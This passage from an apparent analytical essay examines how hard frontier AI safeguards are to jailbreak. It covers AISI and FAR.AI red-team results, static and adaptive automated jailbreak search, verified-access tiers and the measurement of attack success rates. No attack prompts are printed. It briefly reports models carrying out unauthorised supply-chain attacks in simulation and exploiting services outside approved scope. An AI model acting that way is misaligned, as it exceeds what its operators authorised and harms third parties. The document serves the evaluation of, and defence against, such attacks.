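OpenAI's main reply is that AISI had help that no real attacker would get. The testers could read the safety reasoner's chain of thought and the exact wording of the policy it enforced, and they saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. This information let them tell whether a change had brought an attack closer to working, even when the attempt failed. An ordinary user typically learns only that the model refused or that the system blocked an answer, and has to guess why. Ordinary attackers also risk losing their accounts while they experiment.

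AISI's extra access is a strong reason not to use its hours as an estimate of how long an outsider would need. A jailbreak that took AISI an afternoon to find might take an outsider weeks, though OpenAI gives no figure for the difference. The extra access is a weaker reason to doubt that the safeguards can be broken, because it helps with finding a jailbreak, and someone who receives the finished jailbreak may be able to use it without that access.

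Access alone does not explain the result either. OpenAI gave the private red-teaming firms that tested GPT-5.6 much the same view of the safeguards. Four such firms later had controlled access similar to Astra's and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. The testers' skill, their methods and the strength of the system must also matter.

OpenAI also replies that it worked to reproduce and fix the jailbreaks AISI had reported before the launch. AISI expects further testing to find similar ones. Both statements appear in OpenAI's own system card, which makes this the best-attested item in the record, because a company has little reason to exaggerate how easily outsiders broke its product. However, the card describes AISI's jailbreaks only for cybersecurity, where much legitimate work resembles an attack, so it doesn't show that GPT-5.6's biology safeguards were as easy to break.

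### Whether it has become harder since

The best recent evidence against this view comes from GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model refused 91.5% of the company's cybersecurity test jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The increase was much larger in biology, where the refusal rate rose from 5.8% to 97.3% on attacks that sought high-risk help and from 10.3% to 98.2% on attacks that sought the most severe kind.

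These numbers make the models look further apart than they are. OpenAI built the test from prompts that attacker models had written to get past earlier GPT models, so the older models were bound to do badly. But half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate Astra's training data, which makes the result more convincing because Astra is less likely to have simply learned the attacks in the test. OpenAI also reports an improvement against attackers that adjust their strategy over a conversation.

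All these tests leave out the classifiers, so they measure how well the main model holds up alone. Even at 91.5%, it would not hold up for long against somebody with several methods to try. Suppose that an attacker has eight different attacks, that each has the average chance of failing, and that they fail independently. The chance that all eight fail is

0.915⁸ ≈ 0.49

so there is about an even chance that at least one gets past the model's refusals. It would then have to get past the classifiers too. Real attacks are not independent, and the attacker would probably need more than eight, but the example shows how a large gain in the refusal rate can turn into a modest number of extra attempts.

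The results for Astra's complete system were more impressive. Jailbreaks reported for earlier models, and systematic variations on them, no longer produced working exploits on OpenAI's benchmark. The private firms found nothing that met the criteria. But OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got help with developing exploits, and the company added protections against them. So shortly before Astra's release, people with privileged access and a great deal of computing power could break at least some of its safeguards. One measured part of the search took an estimated 200,000 A100 GPU hours, not counting the computing used by the attacking models.

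OpenAI lists no AISI jailbreak test of Astra, so the team with the perfect record has published no verdict on the system with the strongest claim to have improved. AISI did publish a study of Astra in September 2026, in which the model carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulation, but that finding concerns the model's own behaviour, not how well its safeguards resist a malicious user. By late November, AISI's red team had announced no universal jailbreak of Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon. The lack of an announcement is weak evidence either way, because AISI shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies.

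Fable 5 is the other possible exception, since AISI had made only partial progress on it by the launch. AISI's claim to have broken everything it tested predates Fable 5. The clean result of Anthropic's outside bounty is weak evidence about how AISI would have done with more time, because expert red-teamers broke an earlier Anthropic system that had also survived a bounty. Given that precedent, AISI would probably have broken Fable 5, but nobody has shown that it did.

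A perfect record is also less conclusive than it sounds. Imagine a team that has attacked 20 systems and broken all of them. If one system in seven were actually able to resist this team, the chance of such a run would be

(6/7)²⁰ ≈ 0.05

so a run of 20 successes can't confidently rule out that some systems would hold. The calculation treats the systems as a random sample, when developers have in fact been changing their defences from one release to the next. What AISI's record does rule out, fairly firmly, is that resistance to experts was common among the systems it attacked up to 2025.

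### Public claims of jailbreaks

Many people outside government also say they have broken the latest models. Davies says jailbreaking looks very easy from Twitter and perhaps very hard from the companies' papers. Both impressions can be accurate because protection varies so much between fields.

A public claim of a universal jailbreak is harder to assess. A screenshot can show that a model gave one answer, but not that the same method works across a field. Most readers can't tell whether a technical answer is correct, and they have no way to know how many attempts failed before it. Such a claim should count as unconfirmed until the developer or an independent tester has reproduced the attack over many requests and checked the answers. It may still be true, because some public attacks do work, including the one AISI used in its ten-minute test.

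By the same standard, outsiders can't check some of AISI's own record. It doesn't name the models in its main comparison, and it sensibly withholds details of its high-risk tests to prevent misuse, so readers have to trust the results. That trust seems reasonable, because the companies receive the attacks and could object. AISI reported attacks on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 to OpenAI, and attacks on constitutional classifiers to Anthropic, and worked with both companies to fix the weaknesses. OpenAI then published the GPT-5.6 findings itself.

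### A higher price or real security

Almost anyone who can search the internet can break a model if it takes only ten minutes with a public method, but most people can't if it takes an expert seven hours and a new method. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its own staff did. The model is then effectively secure against people who depend on published methods, at least until somebody publishes the new method.

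Breaking a safeguard has so far cost a capable attacker little. Most AISI staff can earn up to £145,000 a year, or about £80 an hour over 1,800 working hours, so seven hours of their work costs roughly £560. This leaves out the main barrier, which is the years of practice and the software that made the seven hours possible. Anthropic's bounty of up to $35,000 produced no universal jailbreak of its final 2026 classifiers, so the cost is clearly much higher for people without AISI's experience. But a group that already has such experts, or can hire them, could easily afford seven hours of their work.

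Sharing jailbreaks also reduces the effort each attacker needs. If 100 people use a jailbreak that took seven hours to find, the average search time is about four minutes per person, which cancels out the 40-fold improvement.

Davies himself calls attack time a "pretty rough metric". One difficulty is that it depends on the attackers' tools as well as the defences. Suppose breaking the best system takes ten times as much work as it did a year ago, but better software lets AISI's testers do ten times as much work in an hour. Their measured time would stay at seven hours, but an outsider with last year's tools would need 70. The unchanged figure would correctly show that the best attackers could break the system as quickly as before, but it would hide a real improvement against most attackers.

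Something like this may have happened. After the jump to seven hours, the published times stopped rising. They were about six hours for OpenAI's chatbot in May 2026 and "within hours" for GPT-5.6 in July. The earlier figure is for biology and the later ones are for hacking, and AISI had unusual access to GPT-5.6, so the figures don't show a decline. The New York Times doesn't say whether the six-hour attack was universal, only that it got the chatbot to provide hacking tips. But the figures don't support the idea that the time is growing steadily towards weeks or months.

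Better evidence of security would be a test in which a team as good as AISI's had full access and plenty of time, and still failed. The private firms' work on Astra is the closest published example, but it would be much more persuasive if AISI had repeated it. For now, the rising hours are mostly evidence that attacks take experts more effort.

AISI still argues that strong defences on the most capable and widely used systems can delay the point at which a dangerous ability becomes cheap and easy to get. Governments and defenders can use this delay, which AISI calls an adaptation buffer, to prepare. Making safeguards harder to break helps create the delay by stopping the many people who lack the resources to break them, but it does much less to stop the few who have them.

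## The view that access should depend on who the user is

A hospital's security team and a ransomware gang can ask a model the same question about the same software flaw. A classifier that reads only the question has to treat them alike, so it either blocks the hospital's team or helps the gang. People who hold this view think the developer should find out who is asking and give verified defenders and researchers more access than other users.

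Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) argues for this view in cybersecurity, and Wybitul's *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) gives the fullest argument for it in biology. Wybitul's paper opens with a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher may need the answer, and so may someone who wants to make a virus more dangerous. Safeguards can look for clues in the conversation, but the user supplies those clues and can make them up more easily than they can fake a government certificate.

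Bayes' rule shows how much a check can add. Take the odds that a person making a given request is an attacker. Once the developer has read the request and the person has passed the check, the odds become

odds after = odds before × [P(words | attacker) / P(words | legitimate)] × [P(pass | attacker) / P(pass | legitimate)]

if wording and passing are unrelated within each group. For a truly dual-use request, attackers and legitimate users write the same words, so the ratio for the words is about 1 and a better reader would learn nothing more. The check has to supply all the information. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one asker in 1,000 is an attacker, that 80% of legitimate users pass the check and that 2% of attackers do. Among those who pass, about one in 40,000 is an attacker. But if the attackers work for a government that can set up convincing front companies, and half of them pass,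 the figure is only one in 1,600. Either way, a fifth of legitimate users don't get access.

### From application to answer

Anthropic and OpenAI now run verified-access programmes for cybersecurity that broadly resemble Wybitul's proposal. Applicants first prove their identity, which Wybitul says commercial services can check for less than $2 a person. Wybitul values this check mainly because it leaves a trail for investigators and deters people who don't want to leave one. Riskier permissions require more evidence. Anthropic's lowest tier requires proof of identity and a subscription. The next tier also requires checks on the business, a phishing-resistant login and controlled credentials, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*.

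Authorisation and purpose are harder to establish. A company may pay penetration testers to attack its systems, but the same attack without its consent would be a crime. Anthropic lets approved testers attack only systems they have authority to assess. OpenAI requires legal attestations and restricts customers to approved uses. These rules give a developer grounds to act against a customer who lied, but the developer still relies largely on the customer's word about the purpose of their current work. Authorisation is easier to establish in biology, because governments already certify people to handle dangerous pathogens, and Wybitul proposes that developers rely on those certificates.

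The developer also has to decide which content needs which permission. Wybitul suggests that experts in each field break dangerous work into parts, such as obtaining a pathogen, growing it and purifying it, and rate each part by how often people use it for harmless and harmful ends. The paper illustrates the result for pathogen biology:

| Risk | Example | What the user must show |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Basic knowledge | Nothing |
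| Moderate | Protocols for CRISPR, a gene-editing method | Proof of identity |
| High | Viral surface proteins | Biosafety certificate |

The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a precedent, since it lists the ingredients of controlled compounds as well as the compounds themselves. Wybitul concedes that some dangerous knowledge may not be as easy to divide, because harmless work needs every part of it.

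When the model writes an answer, a classifier assigns it to a category, and the system looks up whether the account has permission for that category. Permissions can be granted separately for each field instead of in ascending levels. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it planned to give some biologists a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity safeguards still in place. Liu describes in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* how, by the release of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had separate verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. If the account lacks permission and the classifier is confident, Wybitul would have the system refuse and tell the user which verification check would unlock the answer. If the classifier is unsure, the system could write the answer but log the exchange and review it more closely before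 showing it.

Logging continues after approval, and verification makes the logs more useful because a security firm that loses its approval can't easily become a different firm, whereas an attacker banned from an anonymous account can open another. Anthropic generally requires customers in its programme to accept data retention, but temporarily exempts organisations already allowed to use certain models without it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026).

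Wybitul claims that verified access can be a strict improvement if developers require it only for requests they would otherwise refuse. A legitimate user can ignore the new option and be no worse off. The argument holds for convenience but less clearly for safety, because an attacker with a good forged identity would get an answer that a blanket refusal would have withheld. Wybitul replies that a strict enough check would deter the overwhelming majority of adversaries, but the few most capable ones would remain.

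Developers can also use verification to tighten access, by requiring it for questions that anyone can now ask. This would hinder people who split a forbidden request into innocent-looking parts. Wybitul considers a deliberately crude system that requires verification for every question about pathogens, and estimates that it would affect 0.85% of queries to Claude. Users would have to verify only once, so the burden per query would be small. But the share of users affected could be well above 0.85%, since someone who asks one such question a year would still need to verify.

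### Glasswing and the model with two names

Anthropic first released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 to a limited group through Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that secure critical software, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Fortune (2026) reported that a draft announcement leaked in March had called Mythos far ahead of any other model in cyber capabilities. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the limited release was meant to give defenders a head start in finding and fixing weaknesses before similar models became widely available.

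In early June, Anthropic gave 150 more organisations in 15 countries access to its Mythos model, bringing the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Anthropic wrote in its announcement that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release. Later that month it launched Fable 5, whose safeguards it judged robust enough.

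Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to anyone, with its classifiers switched on, and offered Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. In more than 95% of Fable sessions the classifiers never diverted a request, and in those sessions the two products performed essentially the same. A set of classifiers and a list of approved customers therefore separated the public from Glasswing partners. The US government apparently had more confidence in the list than in the classifiers. In late June it cleared Mythos 5 to return to some organisations while it continued to restrict Fable 5. Fortune (2026) took this as a sign that officials remained wary of a broad release even with Anthropic's added limits.

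On 6 October 2026, Anthropic merged Glasswing with an older programme for vetted security teams and created three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as investigating incidents and analysing malware, and Anthropic aims to answer applications within a few days. Red Team Access adds authorised penetration testing and can take a few weeks to get. Even at this level, the system blocks the deployment of ransomware and tests of high-risk safety systems. Specialized Access has the fewest blocks and is for organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and transfers between banks. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic and the US government jointly vet each member of this tier.

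Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and Anthropic's own scans found about 5,500 more by October. The partners' figure comes from a survey of only some of them, and Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher. Punto Informatico reports that just over 9,300 patches have been released, or roughly one for every 14 known vulnerabilities. One patch can fix several flaws, and the count may miss some fixes. Still, a head start helps defenders only if they use it to fix the flaws. On 8 October, Anthropic (2026) launched a further programme for critical infrastructure and open-source software, and conceded that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

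### Daybreak and a gap of half a point

OpenAI introduced its own access tiers in August 2026, when many defenders were complaining that frontier models refused to help with their work, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders GPT-5.6 Sol without the classifiers that screen the public's cybersecurity requests. Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI trained specifically for security work, including GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it built on Sol.

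Both companies have tested how much offensive work each access level permits. OpenAI's figures below, from *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), measure how often a model completed sensitive requests such as developing a chain of exploits. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5.5 five times on each of ten simulated cyber operations. The figure without safeguards, which corresponds to Specialized Access, comes from ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026). Because the two companies used different tests, figures can be compared only within a company.

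| Company | Access | Who can get it | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | General, GPT-5.6 Sol | Anyone | 1.5% |
| OpenAI | Daybreak Blue, GPT-5.6 Sol | Approved individuals and organisations | 2.0% |
| OpenAI | Daybreak Red, GPT-5.5-Cyber | Approved individuals and organisations | 57.3% |
| OpenAI | Daybreak Red, GPT-5.6-Cyber | Approved individuals and organisations | 95.0% |
| Anthropic | General | Anyone | 0% |
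| Anthropic | Defense Access | Organisations and some individuals | 8% |
| Anthropic | Red Team Access | Organisations only | 68% |
| Anthropic | Specialized Access | Organisations vetted with the US government | 67.6% |

Completion rises by only half a percentage point between OpenAI's first two figures, even though Blue removes the classifiers, because Sol's refusal training alone stopped 98% of the requests. The classifiers might have blocked most of the same requests if Sol had been willing to answer. But a verified defender who needs this kind of help gains almost nothing from Blue. The tier is meant for other work, such as incident response and checking patches, where the classifiers can block requests that Sol would have answered.

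An attacker who got hold of a Blue account would gain much more than one would expect from the 2.0% figure. The example request that OpenAI printed is undisguised. Sol's refusals are much weaker against jailbreaks, and stopped only 59% of those in OpenAI's cybersecurity test. On a Blue account, the only remaining safeguards are those refusals and whatever monitoring OpenAI does.

A developer can switch a classifier off for one customer and leave it on for another, but refusals are part of the trained model, so OpenAI had to train a different model to give Red customers a more willing assistant. Anthropic apparently gets a similar result by changing only the classifiers. Under Red Team Access, Opus 5.5 was never blocked and did as well as it did with no safeguards, so its own refusals can't have hindered those users much. This approach makes the tiers easier to run but leaves the public version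 more dependent on its classifiers.

OpenAI kept the restrictions for its stronger models. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports a test of exploits that work remotely, in which GPT-6 Astra with Daybreak Blue refused every task and GPT-6 Cyber, launched on 5 November 2026, completed 95%. So even users who had passed Blue's checks couldn't get this kind of work from Astra. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber "Critical" for cybersecurity, one level above GPT-5.6-Cyber, and at launch offered it only to selected Red customers. OpenAI also added identity and account requirements and had the model check in with OpenAI more often during high-risk work, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*.

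### Who gets through the check

The simplest way for an attacker to pass a check is to use an account that already has. OpenAI has required individual Daybreak customers to log in with a hardware security key, a small physical device, since 1 September 2026. This makes a stolen password much less useful, but it doesn't stop an approved customer from renting out access, and it may not help if an attacker controls a computer that is already logged in. The risk also grows with the programme. Suppose that each approved account has one chance in 1,000 of falling into the wrong hands in a year. With 200 accounts, the chance of at least one such case is

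1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18

and with 5,000 accounts it is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99

Glasswing had about 200 member organisations in June, many of which probably have several users, and OpenAI says Daybreak includes thousands of security professionals. A programme that reaches most of the defenders who need it will probably also admit some attackers.

Malicious insiders are a harder case because they can pass every check without faking anything. In the formula above, they are as likely to pass as anyone else, so passing doesn't change the odds that a user is one. Only monitoring can catch them, and it is least reliable where permissions are widest, since an authorised penetration test looks much like a real attack in the logs. A developer could compare the target with a list the client has approved, but someone has to supply that list and keep it accurate.

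Reputations can be faked too. *Papers at the Front Door* (Avis, 2026) describes the security company CrowdStrike's findings on an attacker who raided South Korean banks using an open-source hacking tool and commercial AI models, including Claude Code. He had asked an AI assistant to write a CV that presented him as a security researcher and listed the results of the raids. Nothing suggests that he applied for verified access, but a developer that grants researchers access based on their track record should expect some applicants like him.

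Avis draws a different lesson from the case, arguing that an identity register wouldn't have helped find the attacker because CrowdStrike traced him through folders he had left open on the internet. The point is fair, but it rests on one careless man. An identity check can still be worthwhile if it keeps people away from the most dangerous capabilities in the first place, and his case provides no evidence on whether it would.

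### Who is left out and who decides

Wybitul accepts that linking real names to requests creates risks of surveillance and leaks. Logs from security work are especially sensitive because they may describe unfixed flaws. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warns customers that the government may gain visibility into safety monitoring. Geudens, in *How KYC and AML laws fuel identity theft in the AI age*, objects that mandatory identity checks create stores of personal data for thieves to target. Anthropic deletes retained data from its Mythos-class models after 30 days in almost all cases and logs every time a person looks at it. It has also promised to let eligible companies store the data in cloud infrastructure they control, which would partly address the objection for large firms.

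The Cato Institute's *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use* argues against governments widely requiring such checks, though it accepts that they may make sense for early access to the most advanced systems in critical areas. It warns that regulators couldn't separate risky cyber work from routine work, would err on the side of checking too many people, and would drive innovators out of the field. It favours first trying heavier penalties, better enforcement and support for good security practice. These arguments are stronger against a general mandate than against the companies' own programmes, which customers can decline to join. But the companies also face the difficulty of separating risky work from routine work, since they have to decide which requests need permission.

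Some of the rules disadvantage independent researchers. According to Anthropic's help page, they can apply for its Defense Access but not for Red Team Access, however good their record. OpenAI accepts approved individuals in both of its tiers, so Anthropic's exclusion is a choice. An organisation is easier to hold responsible than someone working alone, and it can manage its employees' credentials. Some researchers also complain that Blue's limits put them behind attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

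Foreigners face further obstacles. Some countries don't issue the certificates a developer might ask for. Wybitul suggests that developers work with regional authorities and, in the meantime, review applicants from those countries by hand. Nationality can also affect access directly, as it did in the US government's June order against foreign nationals' use of Anthropic's models. Under the joint vetting for Specialized Access, a power company abroad may have to satisfy the US government before it can use the least restricted version to test its own grid.

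Basing access on who the user is gives developers a good deal of power. They write the criteria, judge the applications and can withdraw a security firm's access while its competitors may keep theirs. Anthropic declined to name the organisations it added to Glasswing in June, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it had chosen well. Relying on certificates from independent bodies would leave fewer of these decisions to developers. That looks feasible in biology, which has licences to handle dangerous pathogens, but cybersecurity has no obvious equivalent.

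Checking who the user is also doesn't stop a model from exceeding its instructions. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from misalignment as well as misuse. In its tests without a special deployment prompt, GPT-5.6-Cyber avoided exploiting services outside the approved scope 94.49% of the time, and GPT-6 Cyber avoided it 99.93% of the time. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio argues in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* that the controls that matter for such agents are in the customer's own network, where the customer can limit what the agents reach.

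### The model everyone else uses

Verified access gives some people a way around the safeguards, but everyone else still uses a model that depends on them, so those safeguards must resist jailbreaks. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which proposes verified access to dual-use cyber capabilities, lists two things a developer would need: a system to identify trusted researchers and monitor what they do, and technical safeguards that classify requests accurately and resist jailbreaks.

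Wybitul writes that attackers would need legitimate credentials instead of clever prompting. This holds only while the classifier detects restricted content. If it classifies the answer to a disguised request as basic knowledge, the system never checks the user's credentials. Since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same model, a universal jailbreak of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards could have given an unverified user much of the access that Glasswing partners had.

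One remedy is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the public model. Wybitul considers training separate models for different users. This would be robust because no prompt can extract knowledge a model never learned, but a developer might have to maintain dozens of models. Wybitul also sketches a single model with removable expert modules, though nobody has yet shown that this works. An attacker who kept a module from activating to avoid detection would also lose the knowledge stored in it.

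OpenAI's cyber models only partly achieve this separation. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol on one benchmark of turning known vulnerabilities into working exploits, but Sol did better on a harder exploit benchmark under the standard limit and on a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities. By keeping GPT-5.6-Cyber from the public, OpenAI mostly withheld a willingness to help, which a jailbreak of Sol would supply. The difference in ability seems larger in the next generation. GPT-6 Cyber scored 40.3% on a test of web penetration testing, compared with 32% for Astra, and OpenAI says it beats Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse.

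Verifying users does make the public safeguards easier to design. Once verified defenders have separate access, a developer can block nearly all advanced security work for everyone else, and a classifier can recognise security work much more easily than it can tell an attack from a defence. Anthropic's generally available models now block most cyber work on this basis. In the test of Opus 5.5, the public version stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. The tasks came from a benchmark, so the result is better evidence of what the public version permits than of how it would handle a skilled attacker's jailbreaks.

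Verified accounts may also make account review more efficient. Suppose that 1,000 people a month trigger the cybersecurity classifiers and that ten of them are attackers. If 80% of the legitimate users move to verified accounts, 198 remain, and the share of attackers among the people under review rises from 1% to almost 5%. Reviewers would then find nearly five times as many attackers per hour. The gain disappears if legitimate users don't apply, or if attackers find it easier to get an approved account than to jailbreak the public model.

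## What counts as universal, and how jailbreaks are found and counted

Supporters of all three views cite test results, but the testers measured different things. FAR.AI tried 1,500 jailbreaks on GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, and none was universal. AISI found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of its testing up to the launch that month. Both results are probably right, because the teams used different search methods and had different access.

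### What goes into a success rate

Most tests report an attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests on which a jailbreak gets a usable answer. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons between such rates don't show which system is safer. A comparison is meaningful only if the rates estimate quantities worth comparing and the test measures them accurately. Their analogy is a medical trial that compares three-year survival on one treatment with two-year survival on another, a flaw that a bigger sample wouldn't fix.

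It is easy to make the same mistake with jailbreaks, because testers treat retries differently. Suppose that jailbreak A gets an answer 30% of the time and jailbreak B 10% of the time. A's inventor allows one try per request. B's inventor counts a request as broken if any of ten independent tries works, which gives

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

and makes B look more than twice as effective as A.

Testers also disagree about what counts as a success. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), a test of eight open-weight models, notes that some studies only require the model not to refuse, some require a substantive attempt, and some require an answer that fulfills the request. The loosest standards have become less reliable. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that academic studies often overcount successes, because developers now train models to respond cooperatively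 while leaving out the dangerous part. For example, an answer that opens with "Sure, I can help with that" may contain only safety advice.

The target's settings can matter even more than the attack. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) used the same attack on the open-weight model Llama 2 7B and changed only the system prompt, the instructions that an app's builder gives a model. The new instructions had nothing to do with safety, but the attack's success rate rose from 2% to 58%. With another model and attack, the success rate fell from 54% to as low as 2%. All seven models in the study were small and old by 2026 standards, so the swings may be smaller on a hosted model with classifiers. Still, a tester who reports one rate should also report the set-up.

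A single rate can also hide differences between versions of an attack. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes two further figures. Variant sensitivity compares the best version with the average one:

variant sensitivity = (best rate − mean rate) / best rate

Union coverage is the share of requests that at least one version breaks. For example, if three versions succeed on 60%, 20% and 10% of requests, the mean is 30%, so the variant sensitivity is 0.5, and a tester who reports only the best version reports twice the mean. But if the three versions break entirely different requests, the union coverage is 90%, and the best version's 60% understates what an attacker who tries all three could achieve.

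### Where to draw the line

To call a jailbreak universal, a tester has to choose a field and a success threshold. FAR.AI requires success on at least 75% of the requests in a field. Anthropic's 2026 bounty required answers to all eight questions. AISI found a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity query OpenAI supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

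The same jailbreak can count as universal under one of these rules and not under another. Suppose it has an independent 80% chance of working on each question, with one try per question. It would usually fail a test that requires all eight answers, because its chance of getting them all is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. Its chance of getting a majority, at least five of the eight, is 94%. It would usually count as universal under FAR.AI's threshold of at least 54 out of 72, which it has about an 88% chance of reaching. Anthropic's participants could retry, which would raise the 17%, so comparing results also requires a rule on retries.

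Testers set the threshold for universality within a field because different fields attract different attackers. For example, Gleave says the people who write ransomware are mostly not the people who build bombs, so a jailbreak that covers all of cybersecurity is dangerous even if it is useless for making anthrax. He also thinks narrow jailbreaks, which a count of universal jailbreaks leaves out, may get too little attention, since one that extracts a single key step in making a weapon could be very valuable.

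### What each way of searching can show

An expert working by hand can prove that a jailbreak exists with one reproducible success, however unlikely the discovery was. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that red-teaming traditionally served this purpose, before people started to turn its results into percentages. Manual red-teaming is a poor way to estimate how often attacks succeed, because experts don't pick their attacks at random. When an expert finds nothing, the safeguards may be strong, or the expert may have been short of time or ideas.

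A bounty brings in more people with more varied ideas, and it shows roughly what outsiders can find for a given prize. But the organiser doesn't control how hard participants try and usually has to estimate their hours. Someone with a valuable jailbreak may prefer to keep it secret, so an unclaimed prize doesn't prove that nobody found one.

Automated search can be static or adaptive. In a static search, a tester sends a fixed set of attacks to a model and counts the successes. This can estimate a success rate, and the tester can repeat it exactly on another company's model, but it covers only the attacks in the set. In an adaptive search, the software revises each attempt based on earlier responses, which makes it better at finding jailbreaks but worse at measuring how common they are. OpenAI uses automated search largely to find weaknesses it can repair, and planned to keep it running after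 GPT-5.6's release.

An attacker who gets feedback can need far fewer tries than one who doesn't. Suppose a jailbreak works only if the attacker gets five separate choices right, each with ten options. Random attempts would take 100,000 tries on average. An attacker who can see whether each choice helped can settle them one at a time, in at most 50 tries. Real safeguards reveal less than this example assumes.

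### FAR.AI's test of four models

The fullest public comparison so far, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), uses static search. It tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 through the interfaces that ordinary customers use. It tested Gemini in the week of 29 June 2026 and the other three in the week of 13 July.

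The team prepared 360 harmful goals, 72 each on chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half of the goals include an explicit harmful purpose. The rest are requests, with no stated purpose, for technical information so specific that it has little legitimate use. Two outside experts rated each technical goal, and agreed less about chemistry and explosives, where weapons work overlaps more with ordinary industry.

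Before using any jailbreak, the team sent each goal ten times and counted it as answered if any of the ten responses passed. No model answered a goal that stated a bad purpose. Of the 180 technical goals, Grok 4.5 answered 15, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Fable 5 answered none. Stating a bad purpose therefore mattered when no jailbreak was used. With a jailbreak, goals that stated a bad purpose were barely harder to get answered than the technical ones, according to The Cognitive Revolution.

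The attacks came from 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from public sources, that can form more than 100 million jailbreaks. FAR.AI assembled 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer assembled another 500. Some included a scripted follow-up message, but nobody changed an attack after seeing how a model responded.

Running every attack on every goal and all four models would have taken over two million attempts, so the team filtered the attacks in three stages, separately for each model and field. An attack had to succeed on at least 4 of 8 goals, then 12 of 24 new ones, and finally 54 of the full 72. This filter shouldn't lose many good attacks. An attack with a true success rate of 75% has a 97% chance of passing the first stage, compared with 0.5% for one with a true success rate of 10%.

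The table counts attacks that were universal in at least one field.

| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, of 500 expert attacks | Average cost per jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77.0%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over about $14,000 if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over about $14,000 if one exists |

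The expert pool was half the size of the random one, so comparing raw counts understates how much expertise helped. An expert attack was about 12 times as likely as a random one to be universal on Grok 4.5, and about 26 times as likely on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Expert attacks also did well in nearly every field where random attacks did, so the expert seems to have exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently.

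The team found no universal jailbreak for biological weapons in either of the weaker models, whose developers had evidently put more protection there. When the team sent biology goals without a jailbreak, Google's service rejected 97% to 100% of them before the model wrote anything, and Grok's rejected 81% to 83%. Neither service rejected any explosives goals this way. Gleave's explanation is that companies started with biology, that safeguards take about a year to get right, and that the line between harmful and harmless requests is clearer in biology. Early blocking can't be the only effective defense, because OpenAI's service rejected less than 3% of the chemical goals at this stage, and the team still found no universal jailbreak for chemical weapons in GPT-5.6 Sol.

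FAR.AI based a Minimal Standard for Safeguards on this kind of test. To meet it, a developer must ensure that no known jailbreak from the set, and none easily built from the same parts, reliably gets usable help in the five fields. The standard requires only defences that other companies already run in production, so the developer of a model that fails could have fixed its weaknesses. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fail on these results. Passing is much less informative, and FAR.AI itself calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health" in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*.

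### Who judges the answers

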